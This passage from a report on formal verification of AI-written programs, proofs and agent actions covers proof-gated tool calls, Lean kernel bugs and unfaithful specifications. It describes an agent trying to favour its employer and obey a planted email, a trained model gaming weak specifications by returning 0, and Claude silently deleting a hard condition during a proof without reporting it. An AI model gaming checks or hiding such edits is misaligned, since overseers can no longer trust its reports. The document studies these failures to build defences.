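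The same difference appears in mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years to write. The proof came to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

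Unlike Fermat's theorem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, didn't already have a proof on paper. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an announcement the same month by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and they certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. Finding a proof had taken 167 years, but mathematicians could accept this one without reading all 17 million lines or trusting Claude, as long as they trusted the proof checker and confirmed that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

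### A proof with every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the scheme to agents. The agent works as usual, but each tool call must come with a proof that a signed contract will still hold. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is valid. If it isn't, the agent gets an error message, much as a programmer does from a compiler.

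In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three conditions must hold at every moment:

$$\text{spent} \le 2000 \;\wedge\; \text{disclosed} \subseteq \{\text{consulate}\} \;\wedge\; \text{rating}(h) \ge 7 \text{ for every booked hotel } h$$

The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300 euros for the agency. It releases the 300 euros when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

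The paper follows an agent that tries to favour its employer:

| The agent's request | The Airlock's response |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejects it, because the hotel has no qualifying rating |
| Have Belvedere rated, then ask again | Returns a rating of 5 both times |
| Have Hotel Aurora rated, then book it for 900 euros | Returns a rating of 8 and makes the booking |
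| Send the passport to an address from a planted email | Rejects it, because the contract doesn't approve the recipient |
| Collect the 300 euros before the visa arrives | Rejects it |
| Collect the 300 euros after the bookings and visa are complete | Pays the agency |

The Airlock rejects these calls because the agent would have to prove something false. It doesn't detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack.

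As in Necula's scheme, the recipient's side forms the statement to prove. Each tool comes with a description *D*, where *D*(*s*, *s′*) means that a call starting in state *s* might pass through state *s′*. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* meets the contract. For every state *s* that meets the contract and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove

$$\bigl(\exists s'\; D(s,s')\bigr) \;\wedge\; \bigl(\forall s'\; D(s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\bigr)$$

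The first half requires the description to allow at least one state that the call might pass through, and the second half requires every such state to meet the contract. Without the first half, a call that the description doesn't cover would pass automatically, for the same reason that contradictory assumptions let any refinement type check succeed.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros for each of the first two nights. The amount in a booking request caps the charge, including fees. If the third booking is capped at 200 euros, the total is at most 2,000, so there is a proof that it stays within the limit. If the cap is 210 euros, the description allows a total of 2,010, so there is no such proof.

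Writing a proof takes time, and the state can change meanwhile, as the refund total did when two agents handled order 1043. The Airlock therefore rereads the state at regular steps. A request specifies how many of those steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover every state those steps could lead to. If checking takes longer, the request expires.

The travel contract needs only sums, comparisons and lists, and the sample proofs mostly instruct Lean to evaluate each possible outcome. Ordinary code could make the same decisions, just as a CHECK constraint can keep refunds within an order's total. Proofs are more useful when a safe action is hard to recognise. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a crash is easy to define but a rule that identifies every unsafe acceleration in advance is much harder to write. Nobody has to write that rule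 if the agent has to justify each action with a proof.

### Where a model's verdict counts as truth

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an "expert", here a particular model with a particular prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Its recorded rating counts as the truth under the contract. The checker verifies that this rating is at least 7, but the rating itself depends on the model's judgment.

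Recording the verdict removes one weakness of such judges. Retries made a wrong summary of the garbled message more likely to pass. The travel agent can't gain from retrying, because the same hotel with the same evidence always gets its first rating. A hotel could still write its description to please the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on such cases and fixing in advance which evidence it receives.

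The shop could use a similar contract, with a model examining the customer's photo of the lamp. If the customer sends a photo of someone else's broken lamp and the model records "broken", the agent can prove that a 40-euro refund meets the contract.

### What the theorems assume

The guarantees depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs. | The checker has a bug. |
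| Coverage | Each tool's description includes every state that a call can reach. | A booking can add a fee that the description leaves out. |
| Control | The Airlock's own steps start the contract in a valid state and keep it valid. | The Airlock waits too long before closing the contract. |
| Execution | The Airlock follows its procedure. | Another program changes the amount after the proof check. |
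| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly. | A hotel charges more than the recorded limit. |
| Adequacy | If the records meet the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties defined. | The budget condition leaves out one of two payment accounts. |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock. | The agent has its own internet connection. |

Theorem 1 states that the contract's conditions hold at every moment from start to close, whatever the agent requests. It assumes only sound checking, coverage, control and execution. Under the same assumptions, Theorem 2 states that either a standard contract never starts, the Airlock pays out after the agent has proved the goal, or the Airlock terminates the contract for an agreed reason.

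Both theorems concern the recorded state. Theorem 3 adds fidelity and adequacy and extends the protection to the world, including what the hotel has actually charged. Theorem 5 adds isolation, which makes the guarantees hold for every agent, even a malicious one. Developers then have to establish coverage and fidelity only for the tools and services, not again for each new agent. Under Theorem 5, payment or termination also begins by the contract's deadline, if it has one.

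Under Theorem 6, developers can prove coverage and fidelity separately for a payment module and a booking module, then combine the results. This works only if neither module causes changes that the other's proof left out.

Ciliberto and colleagues provide a Lean version of the definitions and proofs. Lean can't prove that a hotel respects its price limit, so they propose recording who is responsible for each assumption and what evidence supports it.

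The theorems don't guarantee that the agent gets anything done. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, and a system that rejected every call would satisfy Theorem 1. The paper defers measuring how often agents find proofs in time, how much that costs, and whether they complete useful tasks.

### Certificates for language model pipelines

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) reports tests of a design that checks the calculations around a model. The paper distinguishes semantic verification from computational verification. Semantic verification would establish that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct, and Koomullil does not attempt it. Computational verification establishes that a stated property holds given the data the pipeline received, for example that the evidence covers exactly 82.3% of an answer's claims by weight.

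One certificate checks an answer for contradictions. The pipeline splits the answer into single claims and classifies each by whether the retrieved documents support it, contradict it, do both or do neither. If the contradicted claims carry too much weight, a gate blocks the answer. In Koomullil's example, a drug recommendation scores 95% for support although the drug's label contradicts a claim about the patient's kidney function, so a score that counted only support would miss the contradiction.

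Lean checks the classification's consequences, not the classification itself. Five assumptions about model or human judgement therefore remain in the system permanently. They concern:

- whether rewordings keep a text's meaning;
- whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim;
- how an answer divides into claims;
- how much confidence a reasoning step deserves;
- whether samples are independent draws from the same source.

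The certificate lists the assumptions it uses, so a recipient can reject it for relying on one of them. The recipient also has to check for gaps in the proof. Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a proof, and the file still compiles with a warning. A valid certificate must therefore pass both Lean's checker and an audit of every axiom, or unproved assumption, it depends on.

Koomullil tested the contradiction gate on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The gate caught all the injected contradictions, with 6.4% false blocks. A text-similarity method could also catch them all, but only with at least 26.6% false blocks. Koomullil had revised the study's hypotheses over several versions before this run, which makes the result less convincing than one from a first attempt. Injected contradictions may also be easier to recognise than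 those a model produces by itself.

A second certificate requires an agent to prove that each action meets declared conditions. In a test on a file system, it blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, which was below its 95% target but above the 28% blocked by a deny-list of forbidden text patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. According to Koomullil, the log of the attacks that got through shows which conditions were too narrow. About a third of the unsafe actions therefore passed because the conditions allowed them, not because the proof checker failed.

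A third certificate concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts. It is useful only if changing a text's meaning moves its embedding further than rewording it does. That was true for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short, deliberately difficult queries. The theorem behind the certificate is correct in both cases, but its guarantee has little practical value for most of those queries.

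### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Both Koomullil's certificates and the Airlock depend on Lean's kernel, which checks each proof. The kernel is part of the trusted base, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof.

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain data type definitions. An invalid definition could therefore get through and lead to a contradiction, from which the "disproof" followed.

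On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. De Moura describes the fault as a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Someone writing ordinary Lean code would not have run into the fault, because another part of Lean rejects the invalid definition before the kernel receives it. Exploiting the fault took a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura rejects this because an attacker could bypass the restriction and the kernel has to reject invalid definitions by itself. Every proof in proof-carrying code comes from an untrusted source, and Lean's release notes (2026) say that similar faults matter for such proofs.

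A second checker, nanoda, should have caught the false proof. It is an independent kernel for Lean, written by a different programmer in a different language, and it did not have the same fault. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the proof because of an unrelated fault, which nanoda's developers had already fixed when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda fault.

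Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, criticised Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted, and argued for smaller kernels instead. Lean's kernel handles complicated data type definitions directly, whereas systems such as HOL Light and Isabelle derive them from a few basic principles. A mistake in that derivation can't make the kernel accept a contradiction. Paulson added that Isabelle has had such bugs too.

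The kernel faults fixed between July and September 2026 provide evidence on the value of independent checkers:

| Fix announced in 2026 | Who found the fault | Result of other checks |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs was not affected. |
| July 28 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An outdated nanoda accepted the false proof. |
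| August 1, several faults | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI specialised in security | Nanoda caught them all. |
| September 14, three faults | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of them. |

The August results answer Paulson's objection, though they come from a deliberate search for bugs, not from proofs that people had relied on. They also support using more than one checker, but a second checker, like a second model judge, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Lean4lean, a project to prove the kernel correct, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its developers had copied that part of the design. The proof did not yet cover that part, and de Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

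### Faults outside the kernel

A sound kernel does not guarantee a correct proof if the proof relies on other software. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or, much faster, by compiling it and running the result. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports a text function for which the two methods gave different answers. The company used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

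An audit would have exposed this proof, because Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed that it depended on the compiler being correct. But recipients don't always run such tests. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. By mid-November nobody had systematically run those tests on that code.

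Verified programs depend on even more software, since they have to run as well as compile. Lean-zip is a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the program. A Claude agent that had not been told the code was verified ran more than 105 million tests with unusual or damaged inputs.

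The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. The agents' proofs relied on the runtime being correct. The agent also found that a malformed archive could crash the program. The code that reads archive files had no theorems, so this fault did not contradict anything the agents had proved.

For the shop, a proof about the refund function would likewise not cover the database driver or the code that reads the model's JSON. Ordinary tests remain useful for those parts, and the lean-zip results suggest testing them first.

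### Checkers that agents build and verify

The refinement type checks in the previous section depend on an SMT solver's answer that no counterexample exists. Anyone can test a counterexample if the solver finds one, but an answer that none exists comes with nothing to inspect. Philipp therefore has solvers supply a certificate, a list of steps like the six-line proof above, and accepts an answer only if a verified checker approves the certificate.

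AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. For each kind of certificate, the agents first defined a checker in Isabelle and proved that it accepts only correct answers. They then wrote a faster version in Rust and verified it with a separate tool, Verus. One group of certificates has only one checker. Verus relies on the SMT solver z3, so the system also checks certificates for the z3 answers that Verus used. It certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages, including the checkers.

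The work exposed faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Some of the solvers, including z3, could report that a problem had no solution when it had one. For the shop, such an error could let a refinement type check accept a function that overpays.

Even a verified checker can report the wrong result if the proof doesn't cover the code that reports it. In one test, Philipp swapped the commands that end the program after an acceptance and after a rejection. The altered checker still passed verification, but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover the reporting code.

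In another test with planted faults, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that protect the specifications and enforce the process failed in six places. Philipp fixed these failures and tested again. The system still relies on Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, some of the code that reads input files, and the person who reviews the specifications.

Adding more checkers can't replace that review. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a proof of a deliberately misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version was true, so all six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof.

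## Models that write the specification, the program and the proof

A program can pass every check and still not be what its user asked for, like the misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture. Verification shows only that the program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Language models increasingly write the specification too.

### From an English request to a verified program

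Suppose the shop wants a function that refunds the price of a damaged item. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the result might look like this:

```dafny
method RefundDue(price: int, total: int, refunded: int) returns (amount: int)
    requires 0 < price
    requires 0 <= refunded
    requires price <= total - refunded
    ensures amount == price
{
    amount := price;
}
```

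The "requires" lines are preconditions, which every caller has to meet. The "ensures" line is a postcondition, which must hold when the method has finished. A model reaches this result in a loop:

1. A person writes the requirement in English.
2. The model translates it into preconditions and postconditions.
3. The model writes the program and whatever the proof needs. In Dafny, that is mostly conditions that stay true throughout each loop, and an SMT solver does the rest. In Lean or Rocq, the model writes the proof steps itself.
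4. The verifier checks the program against the specification. If the program returned everything left on the order, Dafny would report that it could not prove the postcondition.
5. The model uses the error message to make a repair, and the verifier checks again, until it accepts the program or the attempts run out.

Step 4 is reliable, apart from faults in the verifier itself. Nothing in the loop tests whether the specification from step 2 means what the person who asked for it meant, because the verifier never receives the English requirement. If the model may edit the specification during repairs, it can remove an error by weakening the postcondition instead of correcting the program.

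The refund function is so simple that its postcondition is almost the same as its code. Verification is more useful when a result is easier to describe than to compute, as with sorting a long list quickly.

### Success rates

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, measured steps 3 to 5. They gave nine models formal specifications and had them write the programs and proofs, usually with five attempts per task:

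| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last because models had learned it mainly from mathematics rather than programs. Newer models have replaced all nine, and two cases from 2026 show how much larger the proofs have become.

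The first concerns CertiCoq, a compiler that turns programs in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its stages rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that this stage preserves a program's result. The theorem covers only programs that finish. The model produced about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours. Experts had needed several months to write a 5,300-line proof about a related stage, and the model used that proof as a template. Paraskevopoulou guided the work in English and corrected two proof commands by hand.

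The second is Aria, a system that Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They used Iris, a library written in Coq (now called Rocq) for reasoning about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. When an attempt failed, Aria returned the faulty line, the error message and what remained to be proved at that point, and the model could retry up to 30 times. The model proved every lemma, 79% at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in other Coq collections.

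The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues report that the new proofs differ from the old ones, except in trivial one-line cases. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas in three files that nobody had translated into the unfinished Lean version of Iris, although Coq proofs of similar lemmas existed.

People had written the Iris lemmas, and Aria rejected any attempt that dropped or altered one. Success rates are much lower when the model also writes the specification and the evaluation tests it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested its own system, VCG, with Claude Opus 4.7 on 687 programming problems from VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust. The specification, program and proof all passed in 7.8% of attempts. The paper cites 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Opus 4.7 with a single try per problem. The three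 figures come from different procedures and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The problems also differ from those in the 2025 benchmark, so the added task of writing specifications may not explain all of the drop from its figures.

### Empty, weak and misled specifications

A program can pass verification and still be wrong if its specification is empty, too weak, or misled by faulty code. For the refund function, with a 40-euro lamp and 50 euros left on the order, the cases look like this:

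| Specification | Postcondition | A program that passes | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | Returns the order's total | 80 euros |
| Weak | `0 <= amount <= total - refunded` | Returns 0 | 0 euros |
| Misled | `amount == total - refunded` | Returns whatever is left | 50 euros |
| Faithful | `amount == price` | Returns the lamp's price | 40 euros |

In the misled case, the postcondition describes what a faulty program does, so the fault and the proof agree.

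Weak specifications often look reasonable. For example, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to sort a list, where the specification only requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

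The test data include 182 Dafny examples in which the English description and the formal contract disagree. Dafny accepts all 182, because the original benchmark included only examples that Dafny accepts. The figure therefore shows that verification can't detect such defects, but not how common they are.

Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected five random successes for each language and data source. Roughly 9% had a specification that was too weak, and roughly another 15% had one that translated the original task poorly. Some of the weak specifications came from people, not models.

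Expert reviewers can miss the problem too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a GPT-4 specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, without duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The specification also needed to require that every shared element appear in the result.

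### Three questions behind one success rate

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single verification rate combines the answers to three questions:

- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture the requirement?

They investigated the second question by reproducing a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, which generates Dafny code and translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at the HumanEval programming problems. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function in the separate specification file. The last figure was 2.7% on one harder set of problems and 2.3% on another.

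The prompts in the reproduced system included no request for postconditions. The example prompt showed a method without any, followed by a list of expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and tests them only when the program runs. For most programs, passing verification therefore showed things like that the code was well formed and would finish, but not that it returned the right answer. Most of the programs were still right, but the evidence for that is that 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. The 99.1% figure added little to it.

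Vempaty and colleagues point out that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. Their check looks only for a name from the specification file, so it would reject a useful postcondition written directly in the program, such as "the result is twice the input", and accept a reference to a predicate that is always true. The check takes under 10 milliseconds per component and catches proofs that never refer to the specification they are supposed to establish.

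VCG enforces this check on every component it delivers, which leaves the third question. In tests on two sets of Rust problems, some fully verified programs still gave wrong answers:

| Problems | Attempts | Fully verified | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

Possible causes include an unfaithful specification and errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the software that ran the tests, or in the tests themselves. The totals don't separate these causes.

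VeriContest gives clearer evidence because it tests the specifications directly. There, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of those (41%) had specifications that passed separate tests. In many of the other cases, the model had probably written a correct program but proved something weaker than its correctness.

### Training and repairing for acceptance

Weak specifications do more damage when a model learns from the verifier's results. Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes training a small model to write Dafny programs. The model received full reward whenever a program verified and a small reward for code that compiled. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, out of a maximum of 1.

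Tan then read some of the programs. One problem asked for an algorithm, but its postcondition required only a result of at least 0, and the model had learned to return 0. Another specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. The second shortcut gives the right answer, so a shop using the program wouldn't mind it, but the model learns nothing about programming from it.

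Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the problems and kept 1,149 of the 2,334 in the full Dafny set, removing the easiest ones and those whose specifications were unfaithful or gave away the answer. In a new training run, the average reward on unseen problems peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Some of the drop must come from the harder problems, so the drop doesn't show how much of the first result was exploitation. Tan also inspected only five prompts at each stage.

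Repairs can have the same effect without any training. During the CertiCoq proof, Claude could not prove part of one statement because the method borrowed from the template didn't work there. It deleted the difficult condition and filled the gap with a zero, without reporting the problem. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only when the final theorem needed the original statement. Kan and colleagues' rule against altering a lemma prevents this only when someone has settled the statements in advance.

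### Specifications that match the fault

Developers often want to verify existing code that may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models English requirements together with C programs and asked for specifications. Frama-C, a tool that checks C code against formal specifications, then tried to verify each program. The 1,403 programs came from human entries to programming contests. Of these, 903 were faulty, and the models were not told which ones.

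For a faulty program, a faithful specification should make verification fail. These are the counts for the 903 faulty programs:

| Model | Faithful, so the fault came to light | Misled, so the fault passed | Weak, so the fault passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 36 | 33 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a faithful specification. Most of the other specifications had syntax errors, contradicted the requirement or were too complicated to classify. When a faulty program passed, its specification was more often misled than merely weak, though only slightly more often for DeepSeek.

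Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically by running them on test cases, and their automatic labels agreed only moderately with human judgement. But when people classified 50 specifications from each of the three models, misled specifications again outnumbered weak ones for every model. The models ran with thinking mode off, so they may do better with it on.

An example with a correct program shows one reason why models might follow the code. The task was to count the cells in a growing diamond pattern, which the requirement defined step by step: each diamond is the previous one plus all the cells next to it. The program used the formula

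$$2n(n-1) + 1$$

Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. Given the requirement as well, the model wrote a step-by-step definition that was closer to the requirement, but Frama-C could not prove that the formula agreed with it. The copy would have passed just as easily if the formula had been wrong. Across the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications led to a successful proof 36.6% of the time when it had only the code, and 25.2% when it also had the requirement.

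Rounds of revision gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues had models first work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, then revise the specification using Frama-C's messages. A model judge could stop the revisions even if verification still failed. On faulty programs, revision raised the number of faithful specifications from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek, but lowered it from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5.

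Acceptance was still some evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.5's basic specifications, Frama-C accepted 126 of the 500 correct programs but only 33 of the 903 faulty ones. If a tenth of all programs were faulty, about 1.6% of the accepted ones would be faulty. But the method would reject three quarters of the correct programs.

HoarePrompt, which uses no formal proofs, did better. A model reasons through the program in English and then gives a verdict. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones in a subset of 557 programs. On the same assumption, about 0.8% of the programs it accepted would be faulty. A proof is stronger evidence than a model's opinion only if the specification is faithful, and the specifications here often weren't.

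### Translating the specification back into English

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses two models to check whether a specification is faithful to the requirement. The first translates the specification into plain English without access to the requirement, and the second compares that translation with the requirement. Amster and colleagues argue that a single model given both the requirement and the specification is biased towards judging that they agree. After reading a request for sorting, for example, it tends to find sorting in the specification, whether or not it is there.

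In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array and return the rest. The postcondition is

```dafny
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The first model wrote a specification in which the result contains all elements except the last one. The second model compared this with the requirement and reported that the specification removes an element from the wrong end.

The test used 3,234 pairs of English text and formal statement in four languages. About a third were harmless rewrites of correct statements, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score averages the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of defective ones rejected:

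| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck, with the same list | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Dafny, claimcheck missed about 10 of the 182 defective contracts and wrongly disputed about 15 of the 180 faithful ones. But on Lean it missed 11.6% of the defective statements, while the single model with the list missed 4.1%. A team that cares more about missed defects than false alarms might prefer the single model for Lean.

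Keeping the requirement from the first model matters. When Amster and colleagues let the first model see it, the share of defects that the second model caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

These results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and a stronger judge may not need the extra step. Gemini 3.7 Flash, given both texts and the list in a single call, scored between 92.2% and 95.6%, higher than claimcheck with Sonnet in every language. Translating back changed Gemini's scores by less than a percentage point. However, in that comparison the judge also saw the formal statement, which had lowered Sonnet's scores, so Gemini might still gain from the fully separated version.

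The defects in this test were deliberate changes, and many were easy to spot. In the Isabelle and Rocq sets, most simply negated the statement. Every statement was also short enough to read in one go. Amster and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled, in which translating the statements back did worse than judging them directly.

For the refund function, claimcheck could report that a postcondition guarantees "an amount between zero and what is left on the order", and the shop's staff could see at once that the lamp's price is missing. Someone still has to review the disputed cases, and some defects will go undisputed. If the English requirement is wrong or leaves a case open, the two texts can agree even though the shop doesn't get what it needs.

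### Outputs that a specification must reject

A specification can also be tested before any program exists. Each test case pairs an input with a correct output, and the specification must accept the pair. Software then changes the output, and the specification should reject the altered version. Lahiri measures the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects, rather than requiring it to reject them all, because some tasks allow more than one right answer.

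In the lamp example, the price is 40 euros, the total is 80 and earlier refunds come to 30. The right output is 40, and altered outputs might be 0, 50 and 80. The weak postcondition from the table above accepts 40, but it rejects only 80 among the altered outputs. The faithful one rejects all three. Similarly, the flawed specification for common elements accepts the right answer [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but it also accepts [2] and the empty list. In the full set of specifications that example came from, this method found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human reviewers had missed.

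Running such tests is harder when a specification contains phrases like "for every position in the list", which a computer can't always evaluate directly. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore have a model prove in Rocq that a specification accepts a given case. Their test, COINS, covers the 164 HumanEval problems, with an average of 756 correct cases and 10 altered ones for each. A specification passes if the model proves that it accepts every correct case and finds no such proof for any altered one.

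Scores ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both models from 2025. The scores reflect the ability to write proofs as much as the ability to write specifications. Even with specifications written by experts, the best model could prove all the correct cases in only 50 of the 164 problems. Gemini's own specifications passed the whole test in 46. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a specification is wrong, but a proof that the specification accepts a wrong output does show this.

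With this method, people still have to supply the correct outputs and think of the cases that matter. A specification can pass every test and still be wrong on an input nobody tried. The altered outputs also have to resemble real mistakes. If the only altered refund were 1,000 euros, even the weak postcondition would reject it.

### Asking the person who wrote the requirement

No automatic method can supply information that is missing from the requirement. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Only the user knows whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed.

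Lahiri proposes a research programme called intent formalization, in which software turns a user's informal intent into statements that a machine can check, from a single test case to a complete specification. TiCoder, an early system of this kind, has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. The user sees one of these inputs with a possible output and says whether that output is right. TiCoder then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and keeps approved cases as tests.

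In a small study with 15 professional developers working on short benchmark problems, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. With a similar tool, the shop might have to decide what should happen when a 40-euro lamp breaks but only 30 euros are left on the order. One candidate program pays 30 euros and another passes the case to staff. The requirement "refund the price of the damaged item" doesn't settle which is right, and the Dafny method above excludes the case with a precondition.

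3DGen uses AI agents to translate English descriptions of network data formats into a specialised formal language. A verified compiler then generates the code that reads the data. 3DGen has produced such code for 20 standard formats. The code doesn't need to be verified separately, but the translation from English still needs testing and review.

Users can answer only a limited number of questions, and TiCoder's questions can cover only differences among its candidates. If every candidate contains the same wrong assumption, no question will address it. Lahiri lists seven open problems, including how to choose the most useful questions, how to specify programs that share changing data, and how to describe a change to existing software without specifying all of the software again.

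### Why a famous theorem is easier to trust

Fermat's Last Theorem needs only one line: for any whole number *n* above 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

A mathematician can compare the statement with its Lean version in minutes, however long the proof is. It is also centuries older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to make the proof succeed.

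A program's specification usually has neither advantage. Tan notes that people have to work it out alongside the program. It may run to many pages and have only one or two readers, it changes whenever the shop changes its refund policy, and nobody outside the shop can tell whether it is right.

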